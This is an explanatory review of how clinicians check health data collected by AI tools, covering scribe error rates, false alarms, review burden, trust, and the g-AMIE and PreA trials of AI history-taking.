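# How clinical specialists review health data collected by AI: workload, trust and adoption

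## What AI tools collect from patients and what clinicians check

AI-collected health data is information about a patient that an AI tool gathers through a conversation, a sensor or a recording. The tool typically condenses this information into something shorter, such as a summary of the patient's complaints, a list of suspicious stretches of heartbeat or a draft of the clinic note. A nurse or doctor usually has to approve the shorter version before it affects the patient's care. This is called human-in-the-loop review. It protects patients from the tool's mistakes when the reviewer notices them, but it takes up clinicians' time, which the hospital often hoped the tool would save.

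### Conversations, sensors and recordings

Some tools question patients before an appointment through a typed chat with a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting likely continuations. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Barr (2026) tested a chatbot that asks about the patient's health, helps the patient choose questions for the clinician and writes a summary. Other chatbots also suggest diagnoses. Google's AMIE did this for patients of a Boston clinic in a trial by Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*.

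Taking a patient's history before the visit is an old idea. *The Cornell Medical Index* (Brodman and Erdmann, 1949) described a form that patients filled in before the interview, to gather the facts "without expenditure of the physician's time". In *A Computer-Based Medical-History System* (Slack, Hicks and colleagues, 1966), patients answered questions on a screen by pressing one of four keys, and each answer determined what came next. Later programs of this type grew very large. CLEOS, described in *Computerized Self-Reported Medical History Taking to Support Early Rule Out* (2026), has more than 17,000 decision points, though patients still mostly choose yes, no or an option from a list.

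A language model doesn't need such a tree. It can accept a rambling answer in the patient's own words, compose the next question to fit, and write up the result as prose. Gaps are harder for a reviewer to spot in prose than in a printed list of answers, which shows the questions the patient skipped, because a well-written paragraph can read as complete even when information is missing.

Sensors collect data between visits. Meda and Brennan-Davies (2026), in *Remote Patient Monitoring and the Need for a New Care Model*, list the usual measurements: daily weight, blood pressure and heart rate in heart failure; glucose in diabetes; and oxygen saturation in chronic lung disease. Watches, patches and handheld devices also record the electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity, which software sorts into normal and abnormal rhythms. Doctors prescribe some of these devices,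 but patients buy others themselves, so a clinic may receive recordings that nobody there asked for. Data that patients or their devices record outside the clinic is called patient-generated health data.

AI tools can also collect data during the visit itself. An ambient scribe listens to the consultation and drafts the note, often in the standard four-part SOAP format (Subjective, Objective, Assessment, Plan). *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes three stages. A microphone captures the sound, speech recognition transcribes it, and a language model drafts the note from the transcript. Each stage works only from the output of the one before it, so later stages cannot recover a word the microphone missed.

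### One patient, four steps

Ruth is an invented 68-year-old patient whose heart has been racing on and off for two months, and she has an appointment with a cardiologist. She wears an ECG patch for two weeks, answers a chatbot's questions a few days before the visit, and agrees to let the cardiologist use an ambient scribe.

Some information is lost at the first step, when the AI collects it. Ruth does not mention a cold remedy she has been taking, because the chatbot never asks about it. Her patch works loose when she sweats. The cardiologist notices her swollen ankles but does not mention them aloud, so the scribe, which works only from sound, misses them. Kuhn lists unspoken findings, gestures, side conversations and overlapping speech among the things that never reach the draft, and cites a study of home visits in which speech recognition performed worse for Black patients than for White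 patients. Movement and poor electrode contact also add noise to an ECG, and software can mistake that noise for an abnormal rhythm.

People also answer a machine and a doctor differently. When researchers compared histories taken by CLEOS with histories taken by physicians, the two agreed well on risk factors such as diabetes, but much less on the character of chest pain, such as whether it spread to the arm or eased with rest. The comparison does not show which history was right, because physicians' histories are themselves imperfect. *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking* (2026) recounts that studies have repeatedly found gaps between what patients report and what physicians write down.

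Next, the AI condenses and reports. Two weeks of Ruth's heartbeat, about 1.4 million beats at 70 a minute, become a verdict and a few short strips of trace. Her chat becomes half a page. The clearest account of what goes wrong at this step concerns visit notes. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked physicians at the University of California, Davis to grade 356 scribe drafts from July and August 2024, using these categories among others:

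- An accidental omission is something the physician would have put in the note and the draft left out. Physicians found omissions in 18% of drafts.
- A hallucination is something nobody discussed, which the tool made up. These appeared in 11.5%.
- An accidental inclusion is something that did come up in the visit but that the draft recorded wrongly or pinned on the wrong person, such as a spouse's anxiety medication listed as the patient's. These appeared in 9.3%.

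In 19 of the 356 drafts (5.3%), the physicians found an error that they thought could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. Ruth's cardiologist might also see garbled drug names. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026), a report on a Dutch-speaking clinic's use of a scribe, includes a draft with the Dutch for "patient reports no fun" in place of the heart drug nebivolol.

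The 18% for omissions may well be too low. The physicians graded notes of their own visits, typically about four hours later, and a doctor who has forgotten a remark will not notice that the draft omits it. Simulated visits avoid this problem because the testers know what the actors said. In one such test of five scribes, which Kuhn cites, the drafts omitted or got wrong an average of 26.3% of the key clinical details, and omissions made up about three quarters of the errors. The first figure is a share of drafts and the second a share of details, but omissions were more common than invented details in both studies.

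How Ruth's cardiologist can check the data depends on how the tool collected it. The cardiologist took part in the recorded visit and can compare the draft note with memory. Nobody from the clinic took part in the chat, so the cardiologist can find a missing complaint only by reading the whole transcript or asking Ruth again. The full ECG trace is also available, but few cardiologists have time to read two weeks of it. Full verification means checking every statement against its source. Most busy clinicians will be tempted by selective verification, which means checking only some statements or cases, chosen by risk, by the AI's own uncertainty or by sampling.

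Kuhn advises looking for the errors these systems are known to produce: missing negative findings, questions recorded as answers, and symptoms recorded even though the patient denied them, as in Ruth's draft. He also warns that clinicians may check a note less carefully if it reads as if a clinician wrote it. Physicians changed nothing in 14.9% of the 960 Davis notes with editing data, but 68% of the drafts they graded had nothing wrong with them. A doctor may have read an unedited note closely and found it correct, or may never have read it.

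In the last step, the cardiologist starts a blood thinner, a nurse phones Ruth, or nobody acts. A correct finding can get lost here because nobody is responsible for acting on it. Meda and Brennan-Davies cite research in which staff were often unsure who should review home-monitoring data, answer alerts and follow up. Errors also become more credible at this step, because once the cardiologist has signed a note with a wrong diagnosis, the next doctor to open Ruth's record will read it as a colleague's finding.

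### When the check happens and who does it

Under live supervision, a clinician watches the AI and the patient in real time and can step in. Brodeur and colleagues had a physician follow every AMIE chat by video. This timing is the safest but also the most expensive, because each conversation needs its own doctor. Alan Health supervises its chatbot, Mo, more loosely. According to Brodeur and colleagues, a physician must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes.

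Another way to save clinicians' time is to involve a human only when the software detects uncertainty. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviews a trial of 2,185 outpatients in which a voice chatbot handled reception and a nurse took over whenever the system flagged a doubtful reply. Researchers later identified 40 replies as uncertain or potentially harmful, six of which the system had not flagged. Such misses are the main weakness of this approach, because a nurse who waits for a flag has no reason to check an unflagged reply.

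In asynchronous oversight, clinicians review the AI's work at a time they choose after it has finished with the patient. El Arab and colleagues give the example of an automated phone system that made 1,606 calls to prepare patients for procedures. A registered nurse had to review and sign off every call. Nurses can review such calls in batches, but an unclear answer means calling the patient back. Review just before a visit is also asynchronous, but it has to be done before the patient comes in. The clinician can then resolve any doubts by asking the patient in person, though a clinician who is running late may not open the report at all.

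Hospitals can also check a sample of cases. The Davis physicians graded 356 of 7,545 drafts (4.7%). A hospital can use a sample to estimate how often its tool makes mistakes and whether it is getting worse. Sampling doesn't catch mistakes in the notes left out of the sample, so the Davis physicians still had to review and approve their other notes.

The reviewer is often not a specialist. In home monitoring it is frequently a nurse, according to *Describing digital nursing work in a remote patient monitoring application* (2026). Cardiac technicians can summarise alerts from implanted heart devices before a doctor sees them. General practitioners read pre-visit chats in primary care, and specialists read them before a referral appointment. Meda and Brennan-Davies propose organising review in stages: software filters out routine variation, nurses assess what crosses a threshold, and doctors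 see only the cases that need a diagnosis or a change of treatment. This would spare specialists a great deal of reading, but they would never see a case that the software wrongly filtered out, so the safety of the arrangement depends heavily on the software.

El Arab and colleagues point out that having a professional review the data at the end of the process does not show that the review was informed, timely or independent enough to control the risk. Professionals sometimes also help collect the data. In a study of patients with dizziness, nurses read the AI's questions aloud and typed in tidied versions of the answers, and nobody independently audited their edits.

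### False alarms, review burden and trust

A false positive is an alert for a condition the patient does not have, and a false negative is a condition the tool misses. How many of each a clinician has to deal with depends on the tool's accuracy and on who uses it. *From wrist to heart* (El-Medany, Birdi and colleagues, 2026) reports pooled figures for smartwatch ECGs that look for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm linked to stroke. The watches detected 86% of people who had it (the sensitivity) and cleared 94% of people who did not (the specificity). Results varied widely between studies, so these figures are more useful as an illustration than as a prediction for any one watch.

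Suppose 1,000 people use such a watch and 20 of them have atrial fibrillation. The watch flags 17 of the 20 and misses 3. It also flags 6% of the 980 people without the condition, which adds 59 false alarms. A cardiologist who reviews all 76 alarms finds that fewer than one in four is real. If 1,000 patients of a heart clinic use the same watch, with the same accuracy, and 200 of them have the condition, it flags 172 of the 200 and misses 28. It also raises 48 false alarms among the other 800, so nearly four in five alarms are real.

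The 59 false alarms are part of the review burden, which is the time, mental effort and interruption involved when clinicians check the AI's output. Time is the easiest of these to measure, but even those measurements can be unreliable. For the automated phone calls, the investigators reported that nurses spent 8.9 minutes preparing for each patient with the system and 20 minutes without it. But they calculated the first figure from the times at which nurses signed reports, excluding gaps of 40 minutes or more, and the second was the nurses' own estimate. El Arab and colleagues do not accept the difference as a measured saving.

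Researchers usually measure mental effort, or cognitive load, with a questionnaire such as the NASA Task Load Index, in which clinicians rate how demanding a task was. Interruption is harder to measure. Doctors in one interview study that Meda and Brennan-Davies cite worked extra hours to review monitoring data, and said that looking at it during clinic distracted them from the patient. The burden can also move from one person to another without getting smaller. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026), a review of hospital ward research, concludes that wearable monitors mainly redistributed nurses' work.

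How much of this burden clinicians take on depends partly on whether they trust the tool. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour, such as signing a draft without opening the transcript. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (2026) describes the view of some philosophers that we can trust only people, because a colleague can betray a commitment and a bridge can only fail. The essay also gives a definition from Ferrario and colleagues that suits the clinic better, in which trusting a medical algorithm means relying on it while monitoring it less. On that definition, a doctor who trusts a tool more will check it less, which is sensible if the tool is reliable enough.

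Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the tool's accuracy. Clinicians who trust a tool too much tend to accept its output without enough checking (automation bias), while those who trust it too little dismiss correct alarms. How much clinicians trust a tool may also differ from how much they rely on it. A busy doctor may distrust an AI scribe and sign its notes anyway, and *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, cautions that clinicians' reliance on a tool may change while the confidence they report stays the same.

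## Reviewing an AI-taken history after the conversation ends

A doctor who reviews an AI-taken history after the chat has ended has only the transcript and what the AI wrote about it, and must either approve the result or contact the patient again. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement with guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), a version of Google's AMIE that questions patients but leaves all diagnosis and treatment advice to a doctor. The patients were actors, and g-AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model that newer ones have since surpassed.

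g-AMIE did well in the trial, but the doctors' checking did not. Their edits made its diagnoses worse more often than better, which is awkward for an arrangement whose safety depends on the doctor.

### How g-AMIE works

Diagnosing illness and choosing treatment are regulated activities for which a licensed professional is accountable. Vedadi and colleagues therefore limit the AI to collecting the history, and the patient hears nothing about causes or treatment until a doctor has approved it. The AI must not give "individualized medical advice", meaning any diagnosis tailored to the patient or any tailored recommendation of a test, drug, referral or lifestyle change.

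The system consists of three agents, which are separate sets of instructions to the same language model. The dialogue agent talks to the patient in three phases:

1. During intake, it asks about the main complaint, other symptoms, past illnesses and the patient's circumstances. Before each reply it updates a running summary, which helps it decide whether to keep asking. It moves on when it has enough for a first list of possible diagnoses (a differential diagnosis), or when it reaches a limit on the number of turns.
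2. During validation, it updates the list of diagnoses at every turn and asks questions that could tell the candidates apart.
3. To close, it reads its summary back to the patient, invites corrections and questions, and explains that a doctor will receive the transcript.

From the second phase on, the agent works with a list of diagnoses that it must not reveal, and worried patients will ask about it. Vedadi and colleagues thought that instructing the agent not to reveal the list was not enough, because a model trained to be helpful may answer anyway. They added a guardrail agent that checks every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains advice. It gets at most three attempts per turn, to limit the patient's wait.

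To test whether Gemini could recognise medical advice, the researchers asked three medical students to label 1,309 turns from 100 older AMIE conversations. The students agreed on 80% of them, so the boundary is unclear even to people. Gemini classified 96% of turns correctly when measured against the two students who agreed most often. The conversations averaged 13 turns, so the chance of at least one error in a conversation is well above the 4% error rate per turn. Most of these errors would be harmless, since the guardrail only matters when the dialogue agent has given medical advice.

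After the chat ends, the third agent writes the SOAP note. It first records what the patient reported (Subjective) and any measurements (Objective), then uses those sections and the transcript to write the Assessment and the Plan. Finally, it drafts a plain-language message to the patient. The software requires a fixed template for the Subjective and Objective sections, and the model must write "N/A" wherever the patient gave no information so that a reviewer can see what is missing.

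The template doesn't help when the model omits a symptom the patient mentioned. Writing in stages can make the omission worse, because later sections build on earlier ones. In one case, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then used the supposed absence of that pain to justify ranking an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

The doctor reviews all this on a screen called the clinician cockpit, which the researchers designed with the help of ten outpatient doctors. It shows the transcript on the left, the SOAP note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The doctor can edit everything the AI wrote, and then sends either the draft message or a standard one asking the patient for a follow-up consultation.

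In one of the trial's scenarios, the patient was a 47-year-old woman with burning stomach pain, and the scripted diagnosis was a peptic ulcer. She had vomited something that looked like coffee grounds, which is a sign of bleeding, but she mentioned it only when g-AMIE read back its summary and asked whether it had missed anything. The overseeing doctor added a warning to the message, telling her to go to hospital if the vomiting returned, and sent it.

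The patient had also said she took ibuprofen for headaches. Ibuprofen can cause stomach ulcers and make them bleed. g-AMIE left the drug out of the summary it read back to her, and the lifestyle advice in the approved message covered spicy and greasy food, large meals and alcohol, but not ibuprofen. The doctor noticed that a safety warning was missing but did not fix the ibuprofen omission, although the drug was in the transcript.

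### The simulated trial

Vedadi and colleagues borrowed the format of a medical school exam, in which actors play scripted patients and examiners score the candidates. They commissioned 60 scenarios. Half involved conditions that British guidance expects a physician assistant to handle alone, and the other half did not. Each actor played the same scenario three times by text chat: once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (NP/PA). NP/PAs often work under some form of oversight by a doctor. The 20 early-career doctors, ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants all had to follow the same rule against giving advice, and they wrote their SOAP notes and patient messages without help from AI.

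Another 20 doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience, then reviewed the 180 cases, about nine each. They did not know who had questioned the patient, and the researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for the outcome. Finally, 19 independent primary care doctors, who had the correct answers for each scenario, rated the conversations, the notes before and after editing, and the overseeing doctors' decisions.

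The blinding may not have worked perfectly, because g-AMIE's notes were considerably longer than the others and an overseeing doctor could probably have guessed which were the AI's after seeing a few. The ratings are also noisier than the number of raters suggests. In Google's own summary of the work, *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, Stutz and Harris (2025) point out that only one rater scored each case, although raters in earlier studies had disagreed considerably.

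The main results of the trial by Vedadi and colleagues were as follows, in percentages:

| Measure | g-AMIE | Early-career doctors | NP/PAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations without individual medical advice | 90.0 | 71.7 | 91.7 |
| "Red flag" symptoms covered | 64.2 | 40.0 | 51.7 |
| Top diagnosis correct | 81.7 | 53.3 | 63.3 |
| Patient message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3 | 80.0 | 93.3 |
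| Cases in which edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| Overall process rated poor or very poor | 20.0 | 35.0 | 25.0 |
| Overseeing experience rated fair or better | 80.0 | 65.0 | 75.0 |

g-AMIE took the fullest histories, but it still missed more than a third of the red flags, which are symptoms that the exam writers thought important to ask about. Each scenario had ten of them. Vedadi and colleagues note that even a very good clinician would not ask about all ten, so 64.2% is not necessarily a bad score. It does mean that the overseeing doctor was often reading a history with gaps in it. None of g-AMIE's conversations definitely contained medical advice, according to the raters, while 15% of the early-career doctors' conversations did.

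The diagnostic accuracy figures come from an automatic grader that ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same model as g-AMIE, so the grading could be biased. The grader only had to judge whether each diagnosis matched the one in the script, which limits the room for bias, and the human raters also preferred g-AMIE's diagnoses. The plans for next steps were weak in all three groups. By the same grader's count, g-AMIE's plans included 38.5% of the steps in the answer key, against 32.9% for the early-career doctors and 34.1% for the NP/PAs.

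Acceptance doesn't seem to be a very sensitive measure of quality. The overseeing doctors accepted 56 of g-AMIE's 60 messages (93.3%) and exactly the same percentage of the NP/PAs' messages, even though raters scored the NP/PAs' work lower. The doctors could edit a message before accepting it, and they often did. They saw a clinically significant reason to change the Plan in half of g-AMIE's cases. Their only alternative to sending a message was to ask for another consultation. In later interviews, some of them wanted more options, such as phoning the patient, ordering a test or arranging emergency care. With those options, they might have accepted fewer messages.

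The ratings of the overall process are more informative. A rater could choose "poor" only if the overseeing doctor failed to correct a clinically significant error or made the wrong decision about the message. "Very poor" meant clinically significant errors at every stage. So in 12 of g-AMIE's 60 cases, a serious problem remained after the review or the review itself went wrong. The human groups had more such cases, but this is still one in five, even though the doctors knew they were in a study and the researchers had told them to take responsibility.

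### Review time and mental effort

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full consultation by text chat. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) provided the time for full consultations, from an earlier experiment in which 20 primary care doctors from India and Canada questioned actors in 159 scenarios. Both the doctors and the scenarios differed from those in the g-AMIE study. To measure the saving properly, Vedadi and colleagues would have needed a fourth group, in which doctors like the overseeing ones carried out the 60 consultations themselves.

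The comparison is uncertain for other reasons too. Tu and colleagues told their actors to end each chat within 20 minutes, so a review that took 60% as long lasted roughly 12 minutes at most. Many doctors could see a patient with a simple complaint in that time. Typing is also slower than talking, so the saving may shrink or disappear if the alternative is a phone call. But the review time included editing the note, and doctors also have to write a note after a consultation. If the earlier consultation times left that out, the real saving would be larger than 40%.

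In the trial's direct comparison, g-AMIE's work took slightly longer to review than the human groups' work. Stutz and Harris attribute this to its longer notes. Busy clinicians learn to be brief because writing takes time, but a language model can add another paragraph almost instantly, and the reviewer then has to read it. Some of the extra length was probably useful, because g-AMIE had asked about more of the important symptoms. Vedadi and colleagues found no statistically significant link between a note's length and its ratings.

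The overseeing doctors spent part of their time shortening g-AMIE's notes. A common edit was to delete its explanation of why it favoured one diagnosis over another, which is a little surprising because that explanation lets a reviewer check the reasoning. Perhaps the doctors found it useful to read but did not think the next clinician would need it. If so, the screen could show the explanation to the reviewer and leave it out of the final note, which would save the doctor an edit.

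Reviews that take less time can still be demanding. After the trial, Vedadi and colleagues interviewed seven of the overseeing doctors and gave them a modified NASA Task Load Index questionnaire about reading the transcript, editing the note and message, and deciding what to do next. The doctors found editing mentally demanding, and often said this was because the same note might have to inform another clinician, make sense to the patient and justify a bill. They liked the familiar SOAP format but wanted bullet points in the Subjective section, which was often one long paragraph.

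This evidence is thin because seven doctors rated the effort from memory, and the interviews did not establish that g-AMIE's notes were more tiring than those of the human groups. Vedadi and colleagues hypothesize that they were, because of their length. The doctors still said they preferred overseeing g-AMIE. Their ratings during the trial also favored it, although its lead over the NP/PAs was not statistically significant. A hospital that only asked its doctors whether they liked the tool could therefore miss how much effort the checking takes.

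The doctors saw g-AMIE as a way to hand over history-taking, especially for follow-up visits and acute problems, where building a relationship with the patient matters less. But they said they would always check certain red-flag symptoms and examination findings themselves. For patients with those symptoms, the doctor would repeat part of the interview and lose much of the time saved.

### Why the doctors' edits did not help

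The raters judged the quality of each diagnosis before and after the overseeing doctor's edits. In g-AMIE's 60 cases, the edits lowered the quality in 13 (21.7%), raised it in 4 and made no difference in 43. The edits improved the diagnosis in 12 of the early-career doctors' cases and 10 of the NP/PAs'.

These numbers are small. If edits to g-AMIE's notes were equally likely to help and to harm, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would still occur about one time in 20. With only one rater per case as well, the evidence is too weak to conclude that doctors generally make AI diagnoses worse. But the trial showed no sign of the improvement most people would expect from an experienced doctor's review.

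The raters also thought the doctor had handled the patient message appropriately in only half of g-AMIE's cases. In 43.3% they thought the doctor had not edited the message appropriately, and in the remaining 6.7% the conversation had not produced enough information. The 43.3% includes cases where the raters thought the doctor should have sent the original message unchanged and cases where they thought the doctor should have changed more. The first complaint was more common for g-AMIE than for the human groups. Knowing which problem is more common would help a hospital decide whether to discourage needless edits or encourage more careful reading.

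The doctors' edits improved g-AMIE's follow-up recommendations, which were weaker than those of the NP/PAs, but tended to worsen its choice of tests, which had been strong. Doctors also frequently added advice to seek more urgent care. Vedadi and colleagues found that doctors consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up. g-AMIE's rate of such errors was 12.5%, compared with 21% for the early-career doctors and 14.3% for the NP/PAs, who misremembered what the patient had said. But these corrections could barely raise the accuracy scores, because fewer than 1% of the accuracy ratings for g-AMIE's unedited notes were negative.

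Vedadi and colleagues offer several explanations for the disappointing effect of the edits. One is that the overseeing doctors had general instructions but no training for this task, and at about nine cases each they had little chance to learn on the job. This probably lowered the quality of their edits, but the same doctors' edits to the human notes tended to help. Lack of training could explain that difference only if editing long AI notes takes more training than editing short human ones. That is possible, but the trial did not test it.

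Another explanation is that the doctors did not know what the notes were for. The screen did not show whether they were working in an emergency department or a family practice, and some edited with billing in mind, while the raters were judging clinical quality. A doctor who shortened the list of possible diagnoses to make the note tidier could easily have lost points for it. This explanation fits g-AMIE's results better than the lack of training does, because its notes had the most to cut. It does not explain the worse choice of tests as well, because ordering the wrong test is a clinical mistake whatever the note is for.

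The researchers also mention regression towards the mean, the tendency of an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one. This explanation is less convincing than it first appears, even though the highest-scoring notes got worse and the lower-scoring ones got better. Regression towards the mean is a problem when researchers pick cases for their extreme scores, because some of those scores will have been lucky. Here the groups depended on who had questioned the patient, and g-AMIE's lead appeared across many different ratings, so luck is unlikely to explain much of that lead. A related and more plausible explanation is that a diagnosis with a top score can only stay the same or go down, so even random changes would look harmful.

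Another possibility is that the doctors were worse at diagnosing these cases than g-AMIE was. An experienced doctor's edits tend to bring a diagnosis closer to the doctor's own level, which improves a weaker diagnosis but worsens a stronger one. The earlier study by Tu and colleagues lends this some support. They gave AMIE the transcripts of the doctors' interviews, and it diagnosed about as accurately from those as from its own interviews, and more accurately than the doctors who had conducted them. AMIE seemed better than the doctors at interpreting information, but no better at collecting it. That study used an older version of AMIE running on a different model, and the patients had textbook answers, so the same may not hold in a clinic.

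If this is right, training doctors to use the screen would solve only part of the problem. It might work better to direct them to the things they improved, such as follow-up, urgent warnings and facts that don't match the transcript, and to ask for a reason before they change a diagnosis. Nobody tested this approach in the trial, and a doctor who gets used to leaving the diagnosis alone as a result may fail to notice when it is wrong.

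Vedadi and colleagues expect their results to be a lower bound, because doctors should get better at working with the system as they become familiar with it. That is plausible for the first few weeks. Over a longer period, familiarity could also lead to automation bias, where a doctor who has approved hundreds of good notes reads the next one less carefully. A trial with nine cases per doctor can't show which effect would be larger.

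### How far the results apply to real clinics

The actors made the reviewers' job easier in some ways. Each scenario had a known answer, and the actor had a script with the clues to it. Real patients forget things, contradict themselves and sometimes have nothing seriously wrong with them. Vedadi and colleagues took their conditions from the earlier AMIE study by Tu and colleagues, who acknowledge that most of its scenarios assumed the patient had a disease, whereas much of primary care involves ruling disease out. The trial therefore provides little evidence on whether an overseeing doctor would stop an AI from sending healthy people for unnecessary tests.

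Text chat also suited the AI better than the clinicians, who are used to seeing and hearing their patients. However, g-AMIE often left the Objective section of the note empty, even though the actors could report measurements such as temperature, pulse and blood pressure if asked. Both human groups did better on that section. In the stomach ulcer scenario, the NP/PA asked for the patient's vital signs and got them, which matters when a patient may be bleeding. Google has since introduced a version that talks to simulated patients by live video, described in *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* (Palepu, 2026). Video could give the AI more information, but a doctor who wanted to verify the AI's visual observations would have to watch the recording, which takes longer than skimming a transcript.

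The human groups worked under unusual conditions. Doctors learn to form a diagnosis as they ask questions, and they normally share their thinking with the patient. In this trial they had to keep it to themselves, without any training in how to do so. The NP/PAs had more experience on average than the early-career doctors, and may have been more used to this style of interview. Stutz and Harris warn that the set-up would probably "significantly underestimate clinicians' capabilities", and that the results do not show g-AMIE to be better than clinicians. This problem affects the comparison of notes before and after editing less, because that comparison does not depend on how well the human groups performed.

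Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study, and the researchers declared that they were Alphabet employees and might own its stock. They built the system, designed the test and adapted the rating scales, so independent researchers would need to repeat the favourable results before a hospital could rely on them. The study team had less reason to exaggerate the unfavourable results, such as the edits that made diagnoses worse and the effort of reviewing. The later trial with real patients by Brodeur and colleagues used live supervision, so it does not show how well doctors catch errors when they review a chat after it has ended.

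## Reviewing AI-taken histories just before a clinic visit

A doctor who reads an AI-taken history just before a visit can question the patient straight away, unlike g-AMIE's reviewers. Two studies have tried this kind of review with real patients. In a randomised trial in China, specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each AI report and then finished the consultation more than a minute sooner. In a smaller study in Boston, most primary care doctors who read the AI's histories found them helpful, but about a quarter of the time the doctor had not read the history before the visit. Neither study measured how often the doctors caught the AI's mistakes.

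### How the PreA trial worked

Patients in China often see a hospital specialist without a referral from a family doctor, so the specialist starts with almost no information about them. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested PreA (short for "pre-assessment"), a chatbot meant to provide the missing information. Patients and health workers helped design it, and it ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that newer ones have long since surpassed.

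PreA questions the patient by voice or text and is designed to finish within eight to ten exchanges. It then suggests one to three possible diagnoses, with the evidence for and against each. The specialist receives a report with the patient's complaint, symptoms, medical history and family history, followed by the AI's suggested diagnoses, tests and treatments, and a brief summary.

The trial ran from February to April 2025 at two teaching hospitals in western China. It involved 111 specialists in 24 disciplines and 2,069 patients. A relative or other carer took part on behalf of about a fifth of the patients. The researchers randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone, with help from a medical assistant, or not at all. Just before each consultation, the specialist looked at a report on the patient's phone. For patients who had not used PreA, this report contained only their age and sex.

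Patients who had an assistant's help got almost the same results as those who used PreA alone, which suggests that most patients could manage the chat without help. Tao and colleagues take this as evidence that the chatbot can operate autonomously. But the assistants were there to guide patients through the chat, not to check the AI's medical reasoning, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether PreA is safe without supervision.

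### How much time the specialists saved

PreA shortened the average consultation by 28.7%. The researchers' clock started when the doctor and patient began to talk, so it left out the time the doctor spent reading the report. These are the averages for both, in minutes per patient:

| | With PreA | Without PreA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor reads the report | 0.25 | 0.07 | +0.18 |
| Doctor sees the patient | 3.14 | 4.41 | −1.27 |
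| Doctor's total | 3.39 | 4.48 | −1.09 |
| Patient uses the chatbot | 3.51 | 0 | +3.51 |

Doctors saved about 1.1 minutes per patient, or 24% of their total time. For each minute a doctor saved, a patient spent more than three minutes with the chatbot. In *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a commentary on the trial, Basu (2026) argues that the time saved partly reflects work shifted to patients. That is true, but the extra work may have been only a small burden for most of them. The researchers recruited patients in waiting rooms, where the average wait was about 34 minutes, so many probably used the chatbot when they would otherwise have had nothing to do. It might be more of a burden for people who read poorly or feel very ill.

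Consultation time is the most reliable of the trial's main results, as Basu also says, because it comes from electronic records rather than anyone's opinion. It could still be biased, since the doctors could see which patients had used PreA and had some control over when a consultation ended. A doctor who expected the tool to save time may have unintentionally moved faster with those patients.

A shorter consultation is not necessarily better, especially when the usual one lasts less than five minutes. Patients lost little if the doctors only stopped repeating questions that PreA had already asked, as long as the answers were right, but they may have lost a lot if the doctors examined them less carefully or explained less. It is unclear from the times which part of the consultation became shorter. Patients who used PreA rated their doctors as more attentive (3.87 out of 5, against 3.36),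 which is some evidence that they did not feel rushed.

It is also unclear how much of the saving came from the report. Someone who has just answered nine questions about a stomach ache can probably describe it more quickly to the doctor, even if the doctor hasn't read the report. The researchers could have separated the two effects by having some patients use the chatbot but withholding the report from their doctors.

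Tao and colleagues also compared 80 participating doctors with similar colleagues who did not take part. The participants saw 28.5 patients per shift, 15% more than the 24.8 their colleagues saw, and the participants' patients waited no longer. This comparison was not randomised, and doctors who already worked quickly may have been more willing to join.

The time saved is barely enough to explain the extra patients, and only if each doctor saw all their PreA patients in one shift. PreA was used by 1,380 patients, or about 12 per doctor. If a doctor saw all 12 in one shift, the tool saved 13 or 14 minutes, roughly enough for three or four extra patients. If the doctor saw them over several shifts, the saving per shift was too small, and something else must account for most of the extra patients.

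### What the specialists thought of the reports

At the end of a shift, 72 of the 111 specialists (64.9%) rated PreA as useful or very useful for their clinical decisions. Only 60 (54.1%) thought it reduced their workload, even though it shortened the average consultation by more than a quarter. Perhaps the doctors used the time they saved to see more patients, which would explain why their shifts felt no easier.

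Of the 72 who found PreA useful for decisions, 63 particularly valued its suggested diagnoses and 56 valued its history-taking. The suggested diagnoses are harder to check than the history, because a patient can confirm when a pain began but not what is causing it.

The doctors also rated how much each report helped coordinate the patient's care. PreA's reports averaged 3.69 out of 5 and the control reports 1.73, which Tao and colleagues present as a 113% increase. Basu thinks it is more honest to call this a gain of about two points, because the percentage depends on where the scale starts. If the scale ran from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the same answers would give a 268% increase.

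Basu also objects that almost any structured report would look useful next to one with only the patient's age and sex. The doctors could easily tell the two apart, so their ratings may partly reflect what they expected of the AI. The bare report fairly represents usual care in these hospitals, and a hospital choosing between PreA and nothing can learn something from the comparison. But a paper questionnaire, such as the Cornell Medical Index of 1949, would also give the specialist a history to read, and the trial does not show that a language model does this better.

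### Whether the reports influenced the doctors

Tao and colleagues looked for signs of automation bias in the doctors' notes. They trained a program to distinguish 576 notes about patients who had used PreA from 300 about patients who had not. If the doctors had been copying the AI's ideas, the two sets of notes should have differed systematically.

The program could not tell the PreA notes from the others. Its F1 score, which combines the share of PreA notes it found with the share of its "PreA" guesses that were right, was 0.57 out of 1. Tossing a coin would score about the same on this mix of notes. The numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments also did not differ significantly between the groups.

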